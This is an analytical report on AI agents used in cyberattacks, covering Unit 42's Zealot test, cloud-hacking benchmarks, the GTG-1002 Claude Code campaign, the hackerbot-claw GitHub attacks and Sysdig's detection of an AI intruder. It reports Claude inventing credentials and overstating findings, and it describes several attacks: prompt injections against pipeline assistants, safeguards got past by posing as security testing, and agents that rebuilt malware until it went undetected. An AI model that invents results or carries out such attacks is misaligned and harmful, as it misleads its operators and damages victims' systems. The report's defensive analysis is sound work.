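The clear goal probably helped as well. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans*, which reports on a web-hacking contest where AI models solved 9 of 10 challenges, argues that clear end points suit AI agents because the agents keep working until they reach them. Real intrusions have fewer clear end points. "Sensitive data from BigQuery" is a vaguer goal than the secret codes that mark success in such contests, but Zealot could still tell from it which service to search and when it had finished.

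Unit 42 describes the project as a reproducible framework but does not name the models or give a success rate. It also says that tools like Zealot exploit known misconfigurations faster and more consistently than a human attacker, but it reports no human attempt at the same task. The only published timing is second-hand, from daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack*, which reports that Zealot took two to three minutes to get from first access to the stolen data. That figure excludes the search for a way in, where the infrastructure agent tended to lose time.

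No defender tried to stop the attack. Palo Alto Networks sells cloud security products, and Unit 42 lists eight alerts from those products that match Zealot's behaviour, including unusual access to the metadata service and the copying of BigQuery data to an outside account. The team also warns that current detection methods struggle with AI agents, which is slightly at odds with this list unless the difficulty is speed. An alert at the first stolen token would leave a human analyst only a couple of minutes to respond, so stopping the attack would probably require the system to block the account automatically.

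The company has a commercial reason to present the threat as serious. SC Media's *AI-driven cloud attacks reach ‘functional’ maturity, says Unit 42* took its headline from the team's conclusion, which is strong for a test in a single prepared environment. But Unit 42 was open about the loops and the human help, even though disclosing them doesn't help the company's sales.

The experiment does support a narrower conclusion: once an agent has the token of a service account with too many permissions, it can work out how to combine them without a list of steps or a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to its maker). Such accounts are common. Claw Times, citing another cloud-security company, Wiz, reports that 19% of organisations have internet-exposed software on machines whose permissions reach sensitive internal assets, and that in 6% such machines have a path to administrator rights. An attacker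 would still need a flaw in the exposed software to get the token, so these percentages are not the share of organisations that Zealot could steal from.

### Other tests in cloud environments

OpenAI has tested its models on a very similar attack in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The model has to exploit a vulnerable web application, steal credentials and change access rules to move further. Every model OpenAI lists, starting with GPT-5.2, passed, and so did GPT-5.5.

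But a pass requires only one success in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would pass about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.81). Chance may also explain the odd results on another scenario, involving a leaked token, which GPT-5.2-Codex passed, the newer GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed, and GPT-5.5 passed. OpenAI also says that its simulated networks have no active defences and contain fewer distractions than real ones. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios, so the set can hardly distinguish between stronger models. OpenAI no longer includes it in the tests listed for GPT-5.6.

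Wiz reported much weaker results for AI agents. Its *Cyber Model Arena* includes 20 challenges in which an agent must exploit misconfigurations on various cloud platforms. The best combination, Gemini 3 Pro in Google's own coding assistant, solved 40% of them, and a challenge counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. GPT-5.2, which had passed OpenAI's Azure scenario, solved at most 10%. Wiz had concluded in an earlier report on the same benchmark, *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark*, that cloud exploitation was "still out of reach" for AI agents.

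That conclusion is too reassuring, because a criminal who can try many companies does not need to succeed against most of them. The results are also getting old, as the benchmark includes neither Claude Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5, the first models to complete the attack on AISI's simulated corporate network. In Irregular's September tests, which were not specific to the cloud, GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the medium-difficulty challenges, twice the share that GPT-5.6 Sol solved.

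The harness probably explains part of the difference between Wiz's results and Unit 42's. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 40% to 15% when Wiz ran it in a different coding assistant. Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena* explains that the agents used only their ordinary tools. Unit 42, by contrast, built Zealot for cloud attacks, and people helped it when it got stuck. Zealot also had to succeed in only one environment, which Unit 42 had designed.

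*Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), a paper from Sola Security, which sells an AI system for cloud investigations, suggests that general coding agents still have trouble mapping a whole network of permissions. In its test, agents answered questions that a defender might ask about a cloud account. When asked which attack paths lead to privileged roles, Claude Code scored 0.44 and OpenAI's Codex 0.46, compared with 0.83 for Sola's own product. Sola had a commercial interest in that result. An agent with a mediocre score could also still be a capable intruder, because an attacker needs to find only one path, while a defender needs to find them all.

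The exercise on AISI's own research platform is the best comparison with Zealot because nobody had planted the weaknesses. The exercise used a copy of the platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud, with the same defences but no real data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that staff directed some of the work but also ran a model as an autonomous agent. The agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and had to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read.

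The autonomous agent and the staff-directed search both found a serious mistake in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could chain five independent steps to gain more permissions and reach other people's work and data. One model found this attack for less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is stronger evidence than Zealot's success that agents can find unknown combinations of permissions in a real cloud setup, although the agent again started from inside.

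AISI also examined detection, which Unit 42 did not test. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one, with sensors on the machines, detected some of it, including the agent's repeated attempts to take on other identities. Persistence can therefore expose an agent as well as help it get past a refusal, provided that the company records refused requests and a person or program responds to them.

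## The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service and traced it to an espionage campaign. The operators were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state with high confidence. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. By then as many as four intrusions had succeeded, according to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*. Anthropic did not name the victims but said that the US government was not among them.

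Anthropic published the case in November and called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention", but people still made several important decisions in each intrusion.

### What the operators and the agent did

The operators built a harness that split each intrusion into tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude, and tracked the results over several days. The agents mostly used free security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, so the operators presented the campaign as legitimate security testing.

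| Phase | Operators | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Chose the organisation and started the run | Almost nothing |
| Reconnaissance | Gave general direction and reviewed the results | Mapped the networks of several targets at once |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Approved the exploitation | Found flaws, wrote attack programs, tested them and used them |
| Credentials and lateral movement | Reviewed stolen credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened |
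| Data theft | Approved the final selection of data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value |
| Documentation | Apparently handed lasting access to other teams | Recorded the systems, credentials and methods |

Anthropic gives timings for two examples. In the first, the agent scanned a target and found a server-side request forgery flaw, the same class of weakness that Zealot later exploited in Unit 42's experiment. It wrote an attack program, confirmed that it would work and reported back. A person reviewed the report and approved the attack. The agent then broke in and began looking for administrators' pages and cloud metadata services. The agent worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

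In the second example, the agent logged in to a database with stolen credentials, extracted account details and picked out the accounts with the most permissions. This took two to six hours, while the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to keep. Before that approval, the agent had already created a backdoor account and downloaded the data, so the human check did little to limit the damage.

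### What the 80 to 90% estimate counts

Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. It inferred this from the speed of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity, but has not published a calculation. It is also unclear what the percentage measures, because Anthropic applies it to "tactical operations" in the full report but to the whole campaign in its shorter announcement. If every scan and login attempt counts as one operation, a fast agent will account for most of the total regardless of how important the human decisions were.

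Anthropic puts human work at 10 to 20% of the total effort, but in its two examples combined, the human share of working time is about 4 to 5%. People spent 7 to 30 minutes on reviews and the agent worked for 3 to 10 hours, and the percentages come from comparing the two low ends and the two high ends. Anthropic must therefore be counting more than these reviews or using a measure other than time.

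The estimate of tactical work doesn't include building the harness. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. But the operators could reuse the harness for every target. If it had taken 600 hours to build, for example, that would average 20 hours per target across 30 targets, or 2 hours across 300.

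Anthropic could also see only what happened on its own service. Its figures would leave out any research the operators did before choosing targets, any use of other companies' models, and the work of the teams that later took over the access.

Klein also estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people, and described the operator as able to "scale themselves fairly dramatically". This is easier to interpret than his other estimate because it is an informed guess about labour saved, which doesn't require the agent to have worked alone.

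The speed of the attack proves less than Anthropic suggests. At its peak, the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first published the figure as thousands of requests per second and corrected it the next day.) A person could not have typed each command that fast, but an ordinary script could have sent them, so the speed is evidence of automation rather than autonomy. Anthropic also observed that the agent took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests it was analysing stolen material itself instead of explaining it to a person. That is better evidence of autonomy, because a fixed script could not have judged the value of unfamiliar documents.

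### Invented credentials and overstated successes

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Klein told Mint that the operators' messages included "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?"

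Some of these errors are easy to catch. An invented password fails the first time the agent tries it, although the failed login may alert the defenders if the network is monitored. A claim that a stolen document is secret or valuable is harder to check, because someone has to know what is already public and what the intelligence service wants.

False findings compound over a long chain, just as failed steps do. If one in ten of an agent's findings is false and a plan relies on five of them, the chance that all five are true is about 59% (0.9^5), assuming the errors are independent. A human check before each important step stops a false finding from spreading but also delays the agent. CyberScoop counts at least four such checks in Anthropic's diagram of the attack, and Anthropic estimates four to six decision points per intrusion.

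Anthropic did not say how often Claude invented results, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this checking was necessary. Attackers have since automated some of the checking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that told its agents to provide evidence for the software flaws they reported. The agents also tested attack programs on copies of the target product in a laboratory. Automated checking works for software flaws because a test gives a clear result, but it would not help much with judging the value of a stolen document.

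### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Much of the criticism concerned missing evidence. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the addresses of attackers' servers that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing tools could detect the techniques it described. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

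Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it has information-sharing agreements with. This may have helped those organisations, but it did not let independent researchers check the account. The news site BleepingComputer also asked for technical information and got no answer, according to its article in the AI Incident Database. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators for several other groups.

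Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but said outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done as well. This matters because scanners and password crackers already automate much of an intruder's work. Anthropic's table of tasks and approvals partly answers her question about human involvement, but without logs or examples of failed attempts, it is hard to measure what the agent added.

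The low success rate is also hard to interpret. SC Media put it at roughly 10 to 17% and suggested that either the victims' defences had worked or the AI-driven approach had serious limits, but nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same thirty targets.

Other critics suspected a commercial motive, and the security researcher Daniel Card dismissed the report as "marketing guff". Anthropic sells Claude, and it argues in the report that defenders need Claude because attackers can misuse such models. But it also disclosed that attackers had got past its safeguards and that its model had invented results, neither of which makes the product look good. Its commercial interest is a good reason to want outside confirmation, but not enough to dismiss the account.

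Most of the evidence for attributing the campaign to China is not public. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese state groups, and targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday, but this is weak evidence because an impostor could do the same. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the attribution "unfounded speculation", according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*.

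Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose developer was likely to notice them. She speculated that they wanted publicity, to show Washington what they could do. A simpler explanation is that they found Claude Code useful enough to risk a ban.

### How autonomous was the campaign?

People chose the target organisations. The agent then decided which of their systems and databases looked valuable.

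The agent also chose most of the individual steps, but the harness set the order of the phases. For example, the agent could decide how to exploit a flaw, but a person had to approve the attack.

Much less is known about how the agent dealt with failures. It tested and adapted its attack programs without help, but people caught at least some of its false claims. Anthropic gives no detailed example of the agent finding a way around a refusal, which Zealot did twice.

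The operators decided whether each intrusion should continue and what data to keep. Anthropic's bans then cut off their access to Claude.

These approvals do not prove that the agent couldn't continue by itself. An intelligence service has other reasons to keep a person in charge, since a careless attack on a foreign ministry could expose the operation or cause a diplomatic crisis. In Unit 42's experiment, by contrast, people stepped in because the agents got stuck.

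### State campaigns since 2025

Anthropic's June 2026 study of banned accounts, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), also assessed GTG-1002. It gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, although the group's 30 techniques were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk users. The group stood out for using an agent to link these techniques into a whole operation. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used AI for lateral movement. These findings come from the same company and some of the same investigators as the original report, so they add detail to it but do not independently confirm it.

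Outside researchers have since found similar campaigns. In June 2026, the security company Hunt.io discovered 13 servers in Hong Kong containing victims' source code, attack programs and the operators' logs. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), Chinese attackers had used Claude Code and the Chinese model DeepSeek against targets that included government bodies in Thailand and Afghanistan. The discovery supports Anthropic's claim that attackers were using coding agents in real intrusions, but it does not show that GTG-1002 was involved.

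The methods have also spread beyond China. In September 2026, Anthropic described GTG-20006, a group it links to Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than twenty organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it and tried again until it went undetected. The operators stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions, so the agents handled at least this type of failure largely on their own.

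The closest successor to the 2025 campaign is a much larger one by Vapor Panda, a China-linked espionage group. Starting on 17 October 2026, the group used ARTEX, a freely available harness for AI agents, to attack more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike confirmed intruder activity in nine of them. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company estimates about 140 organisations were compromised, including cases in which it has only moderate confidence.

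CrowdStrike also recovered transcripts of the operation, the kind of evidence that Easterly had found lacking in Anthropic's report. They show an operator giving instructions in Chinese at decision points, much as in the 2025 campaign. At times the agents issued more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person typing. When one route failed, they tried another. At a pharmaceutical company, an agent combined two web flaws to reach the cloud metadata service and eventually gained an administrator account.

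Besides giving approvals, the operator supplied authentication keys from a 2022 file for an attack on a Greek government body. The victim had probably never replaced the keys, and the agent used them to read officials' mailboxes.

Vapor Panda ran ARTEX mostly on DeepSeek, whereas GTG-1002 depended on a company that could watch its activity and ban it. ARTEX also works with many other models, so a campaign could continue after losing access to one. In a notice of 13 November, the FBI said that ARTEX users most often chose DeepSeek's cheaper models, partly because they had no observable safeguards against requests framed as security testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* also reports that some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports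 that Microsoft observed the same speed in cloud intrusions by Storm-0940, another China-aligned group.

On 4 December 2026, the New York Times reported that US officials suspected China-linked hackers of using ARTEX to breach American government systems, including an FBI crime database. China denied involvement. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* points out that the FBI's November notice had not connected ARTEX to these breaches. Investigators had not yet established whether the intruders obtained particularly sensitive information.

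## HackerBot-Claw: an AI agent against GitHub build pipelines

In late February 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw attacked the build pipelines of several open-source projects, including some run by Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. On its profile, the account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. The agent apparently searched public code for weak pipelines and attacked the projects where it found them, whereas the operators of the espionage campaigns chose their victims first. The worst damage was to Trivy, a security scanner that thousands of organisations run in their pipelines.

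### How a stranger can attack a build pipeline

Build pipelines run strangers' code to test it, so GitHub's usual setting withholds the project's secrets from jobs that handle a stranger's proposed change. But some projects choose a setting that gives these jobs the project's own permissions, to correct formatting, for example. If such a job also runs the proposed code, the stranger can steal the project's credentials. In some projects, a stranger can start a job just by opening an issue (a bug report or request) or posting a comment.

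A job can also run a stranger's text by mistake. If a script inserts a file name into a command without marking it as plain text, the computer may run part of the name as a command. The same can happen with the name of a branch, which is a separate copy of the code that somebody is working on.

Some jobs pass a stranger's text to an AI assistant, which may follow instructions in the text as if they came from its owner. This is called prompt injection. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which examined 1,033 AI-assisted pipeline components, describes two versions of this attack. The assistant may misuse its own tools, or a later script may execute what the assistant wrote.

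### What the agent attacked

StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for build pipelines, published the first detailed account on 1 March. According to *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), the agent worked from an index of 9 classes of weakness with 47 sub-patterns. It scanned public projects, checked whether a weakness was real, and submitted an attack. Some of the proposed changes were trivial, such as a single blank line, because the attack was in the branch name.

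*When an AI agent came knocking*, Datadog's own account by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports 16 proposed changes, two issues and eight comments between 27 February and 2 March.

| Target | Weakness attacked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular directory of software | Job ran proposed code with the project's permissions | Agent stole a token that could change the project |
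| Akri, a cloud project | Job ran proposed code after a comment from any user | Attack code ran |
| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | Job pasted a file name into a command | Attack code ran and created a harmless branch |
| Microsoft's AI Discovery Agent | Job pasted a branch name into a command | Attack code probably ran |
| RustPython, a programming tool | Job pasted a branch name into a command | Attack started but failed on an encoding error |
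| Ambient Code's platform | AI reviewer read the project's instructions from the proposed change | Reviewer refused |
| Datadog's monitoring agent | AI assistant read new issues | Assistant refused |
| Trivy | Job ran proposed code with the project's permissions | Attacker took over the project |

Sharma's count of successful attacks varies between four and six of the seven targets. Cohen (2026) confirmed only three projects in which attack code ran: Trivy, awesome-go and Akri. Datadog later confirmed a fourth. In Microsoft's project, the evidence is a step that took more than two and a half minutes instead of milliseconds, which suggests that the job was downloading the attacker's script.

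Datadog's timings show that defenders have little time to respond. The pipeline ran the agent's first command 17 seconds after the agent proposed the change, but the command failed. Datadog's AI system for reviewing changes raised an alert 16 seconds later. The agent submitted a second version after 18 minutes. The alert did not block the job, and this time the attack worked within about 15 seconds.

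Permissions limited the damage. Datadog does not let automated jobs change the main code or approve changes, and this job held no critical secrets. The company fixed the flaw about 11 hours after the first attempt.

### The AI reviewers that refused

Job logs quoted by Sharma confirm early reports that an AI reviewer refused the attacker's instructions. At Ambient Code, the agent replaced a file that Claude Code reads as standing instructions for the project. The new instructions were to alter the project's front page and post a fake approval. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, posted a warning about prompt injection instead. It also refused a subtler version written as ordinary review guidelines. That review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

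According to Datadog's logs, its issue-sorting assistant, also based on Claude, likewise recognised both of the agent's attempts and continued with its normal task.

Datadog's permission limits also worked, although Sharma concludes that Claude's detection was the only defence that did. Ambient Code's reviewer also had no tools for changing files, so if the attack had worked on it, it could have posted the false approval but not altered the code.

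Four refusals are too few to show that such reviewers are safe. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimates that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of getting a prompt injection past Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance with the older Sonnet 4.5. Opening an issue is free, so an attacker can easily make 100 attempts.

### The takeover of Trivy

Sharma blames hackerbot-claw for stealing the token that gave the attacker control of Trivy. A job ran the agent's code early on 28 February, and 19 minutes later somebody used the stolen token to write directly to the project.

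Later evidence suggests the theft happened a day earlier. BoostSecurity Labs' *MegaGame10418* traces it to another account, MegaGame10418, which attacked the same pipeline just after midnight UTC on 27 February. The attacker's collection server probably received the token within ten minutes, about five hours before hackerbot-claw's campaign began. Robert, who reproduces a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer built from audit logs, dates the first misuse of the token to noon that day. Hackerbot-claw proposed its change to Trivy 15 hours later.

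The maintainer thinks the same attacker probably controlled both accounts. Even so, a person may have carried out the most damaging theft without the agent. MegaGame10418's script used a well-known method for reading secrets from a pipeline's memory, and nothing in the script required an AI model.

The attacker used the token to make Trivy's repository private, put an empty one in its place and delete years of releases. The attacker also published a tampered Trivy extension for a popular code editor. According to *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the extension tried to use AI coding agents on developers' computers to collect and send out secrets.

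Someone left a message in the project joking that they had revoked the leaked token and that Trivy was now safe. The mass deletion of releases began about 20 hours later.

### Was it an agent or a script?

No transcripts of the agent's work have appeared, so the evidence that it was autonomous is indirect. Its profile claims autonomy, but this is weak evidence because anyone could make that claim. Pillar Security considers autonomous operation highly likely, citing public automation files, a scoreboard updated after each attempt, and session identifiers on the proposed changes. An ordinary script could produce all of these. BoostSecurity Labs identifies the harness as OpenClaw, a freely available AI agent.

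The attacks' close fit to their targets is better evidence. The text aimed at Datadog's assistant referred to specific safety instructions in its prompt and told it to ignore them. At awesome-go, the agent revised its attack over six attempts in 18 hours. The first four failed because of problems fetching code, and the sixth stole the token. A fixed script could hardly have written plausible review guidelines for one project and a tailored bug report for another.

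But a person working with a chatbot could have done both. A person could also manage sixteen proposed changes in four days, unlike the 1,500 commands an hour that CrowdStrike saw from Vapor Panda's agents. Robinson (2026) calls the campaign autonomous in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, a warning to open-source developers, but Cohen's "autonomous or semi-autonomous" fits the evidence better.

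Nobody has publicly identified the operator. GitHub banned both accounts. MegaGame10418 was created on 16 January, and in late January the operator used it to try a similar attack, possibly as practice, on a test project that appears to have been a security training exercise. The operator's claim on the profile to be doing research is hard to reconcile with deleting releases and publishing malware.

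A person presumably decided that the agent should look for weak pipelines, and the agent seems to have chosen the individual projects. Trivy may be an exception, because the other account had already attacked it.

The agent also appears to have chosen most of its steps, although the index limited it to known types of weakness. Assuming no person was helping, it revised and resubmitted some attacks that failed. It is unknown who decided when to stop, because the operator may have ended the campaign before GitHub banned the account.

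### The credentials that stayed valid

Aqua Security, the company that maintains Trivy, disclosed the February breach on 1 March and began replacing its credentials. On 19 March, an attacker used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The February breach led to this second one. Aqua Security admits in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that the replacement "was not fully comprehensive" and had left the attacker with access.

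Exactly how this happened is less certain. BoostSecurity Labs' *20 Days Later* (2026) calls it highly likely that Aqua had never replaced the original token, but another version of the same post, by Proulx (2026), says the route was still under investigation. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), a public vulnerability record, offers another explanation. Aqua replaced its credentials over a few days rather than all at once, so the attacker could have used an old token to steal the new ones.

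The March attack spread much further. The attacker altered the Trivy scanner and nearly every published version of the component that runs it inside GitHub pipelines. More than 10,000 pipeline files refer to that component. Developers had selected these versions by label, and the attacker moved the labels to malicious code. The code stole cloud keys and other credentials before running the normal scan, so the jobs seemed to finish as usual. Aqua says it contained the attack in about three hours, but some tampered versions stayed available until the next morning. On 22 March, the attacker got back in and published more malicious files.

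A label in the malware attributed it to TeamPCP, a criminal group known for stealing cloud credentials. Aqua considers this plausible because the tools resemble the group's earlier ones, but says the label could be a false flag. The March campaign looks like the work of people using conventional malware, so it is not evidence of what AI agents can do. It is unclear whether the same people were behind both breaches, since criminals can sell or share a stolen token.

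### When the victim's own assistant is the weak point

Earlier in February, somebody published a tampered version of Cline, an AI coding tool, after a flaw exposed the project's publishing credentials. The AI agent in this case was Cline's own, an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5 that the developers had added in December 2025 to sort incoming GitHub issues. Any GitHub user could trigger it, and it could run commands. In *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company says this amounted to letting every GitHub user run commands in the assistant's environment.

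The assistant's job had no permission to publish software, but it shared a store of temporary files with the nightly release job. An attacker could use instructions in an issue's title to make the assistant run hostile code, which could plant altered files in the shared store. When the release job loaded the files, the attacker could steal its publishing tokens.

In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan describes reporting this flaw on 1 January and following up several times without a useful reply. Khan made it public on 9 February, and Cline removed the assistant within 30 minutes. But while replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong token for npm, the package registry. It checked a management page that showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that the stolen credentials still worked. Khan passed this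 on, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish the tampered package, which stayed available for about eight hours. The tampering only added an instruction to install OpenClaw. A researcher at Endor Labs, a software security company, rated the impact as low because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service (The Hacker News, 2026).

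The headline of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) overstates what is known. The 4,000 figure is the number of downloads, and one machine can download a package several times.

How the thief got in is also not fully established. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that an attacker found Khan's test code before Khan published the flaw and used it against the assistant. Khan saw signs of tampering in the release jobs from 31 January, but said only that the assistant was the most obvious way in.

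The assistant made none of the decisions that would count as autonomy in an attack. People chose Cline as the target, wrote the instructions and published the package. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, the assistant obeyed every time, while the assistants that hackerbot-claw targeted refused every time. This may be partly because Khan's text looked like a routine error message with a request to install a missing tool, while the text sent to Datadog openly told the assistant to ignore its instructions. Another possible factor is that Ambient Code's reviewer ran on a newer model.

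Attackers have kept trying to manipulate AI agents with hidden text on GitHub. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026) examines 43 cases. Seventeen targeted issue-sorting assistants like Cline's, and the most common goal across all the cases was to steal the agent's credentials.

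## The May 2026 database theft and how investigators recognised an AI agent

On 10 May 2026, an intruder entered an exposed notebook server, found cloud keys on it and used them to reach an internal database about an hour later. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, recorded the intrusion and concluded that an AI agent was choosing the commands in the later stages. Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions, so it inferred this from the style and timing of the commands.

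### From a notebook to a database

The server ran marimo, an open-source notebook program for Python. Its built-in command line skipped the login check that protected similar connections, so anyone who connected could run commands on the server. An advisory disclosed the flaw on 8 April, and an attacker used it less than ten hours later, according to Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026).

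Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, gives these times for the May intrusion:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since first connection |
|---|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | Intruder connects to the notebook | 0 |
| 18:24:14 | Search for credentials begins | 30 seconds |
| 19:26:31 | First request to Amazon's cloud with a stolen key | 63 minutes |
| 19:26:52 | First request for a login key in the secrets store | 63 minutes |
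| 19:30:30 | First login to the gateway server | 67 minutes |
| 19:32:23 | Last recorded command copies six database tables | 69 minutes |

The intruder took two cloud credentials from the notebook and used them to retrieve a private login key from Amazon's secrets store, a service where companies keep passwords and keys. That key gave access to a gateway server, the machine through which administrators reach an internal network. A file on the gateway contained the database password.

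Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the timestamps show almost 69 minutes, and The Hacker News put it at a little over an hour. The first cloud request came 63 minutes after the attack began. The notebook session had ended 48 minutes before that request, and nothing visible happened in between. After the request, the intruder took less than six minutes to reach and copy the tables, including 113 seconds on the gateway.

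### Twelve requests from eleven addresses

The intruder asked the secrets store for a secret twelve times in 22 seconds, from eleven internet addresses. Many alerts count activity per address, and might trigger after, for example, five requests from one address within a minute. No address sent more than two of these requests, so such an alert would not have triggered. Blocking each address after its first request would have achieved little, since the next request usually came from a different one.

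The addresses belonged to Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' small programs at many locations. The intruder sent each request through the service, and Cloudflare's routing determined which location forwarded it. Legitimate businesses use Workers too, so blocking all of its addresses could disrupt their traffic.

But every request had to carry a stolen key, and the intruder had only two, so at least one key must have been used for six or more of the twelve requests. An alert based on the number of requests per key could have caught the burst. Its threshold would have to allow for a company's own programs, which may share a key and run on many machines.

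None of this required AI. Clark accepts that skilled attackers' scripts also work fast, run tasks in parallel and spread their requests across addresses.

### Sysdig's four signs

Clark asks whether somebody wrote the commands before the session or a model composed them during it. He names four signs that a model composed them live, mostly from the 113 seconds on the gateway.

One sign of an AI agent is the choice of tables. The intruder listed the tables in the database, copied one called "credential" eight seconds later, and finally copied six tables with a single command. The six names resemble those in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, but no Langflow release has a "credential" table, and nothing on the gateway identified the application. Clark concludes that a model was guessing from general knowledge, because a script written for Langflow would have used the right names.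 However, the intruder had just listed the tables. If the six names were on that list, the intruder didn't need to guess, and a person would probably have picked the same ones. A script could also try a stock list of promising names on any database.

Another sign is a stray comment in Chinese that means "See what else we can do." A finished script wouldn't normally include such a remark, although its author could have left one in by accident. Clark grants that a person at a keyboard might write it, but argues that they couldn't do so while sending commands from six addresses less than a second apart. This timing is doubtful, because Clark also says that the commands went out about every ten seconds, and the five published times are 8 to 22 seconds apart. The changing addresses don't rule out a person either, since a relay service can change them automatically.

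Clark also points to commands whose output seems formatted for a machine to read. They printed separators between results, cut some results off at 30 or 40 lines, and discarded error messages. This formatting suits a model, which has to find each result in a block of text and can read only a limited amount. But Clark admits that any one of these features could appear in a well-made human script. In April, an attacker whom Sysdig judged to be human used a script that printed marker lines around its result. The line limits are harder to explain in a human thief's script, which would normally save everything, though a person might want a quick look before deciding what to take.

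The last sign is that the intruder reused information from earlier results. It read the database password in a file before logging in, and it chose a secret about 20 seconds after listing the store's contents. People do this all the time, and a script can too, as Clark acknowledges, if its author writes code to pick out the right values.

Clark's case therefore depends on the four signs appearing together. They aren't independent, because a person who pasted in a chatbot's commands would produce the separators, the comment and the guessed names all at once. The combination is therefore weaker evidence than four independent signs would be. If independent signs were each five times as likely with an agent as without one, all four together would be 625 times as likely (5^4).

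The pauses between commands may be better evidence than any of the four signs. A finished script has no obvious need to pause for 8 to 22 seconds, while a model needs a few seconds to process each result and write the next command. A person relying on a chatbot would have had only eight seconds to copy the list of tables, get an answer and paste it back. An agent is the most likely explanation, but an expert with prepared commands could have worked at the same pace.

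### The intrusion of 29 May and the planted instructions

On 29 May, Sysdig recorded another intrusion through the same marimo flaw, with better evidence that AI was involved. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) reports that the intruder's software requested an address on the server after a reference to it was planted in an error message. The software also repeated an instruction hidden in the command-line output, which a person would not have seen on a normal screen.

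These tests are stronger evidence than judgements about style because the investigator changes what the intruder reads and watches for a response. But a simple program that follows links might also request the planted address, and the repeated text proves only that software was reading the raw output. A good trap therefore needs an instruction that the intruder must understand to obey.

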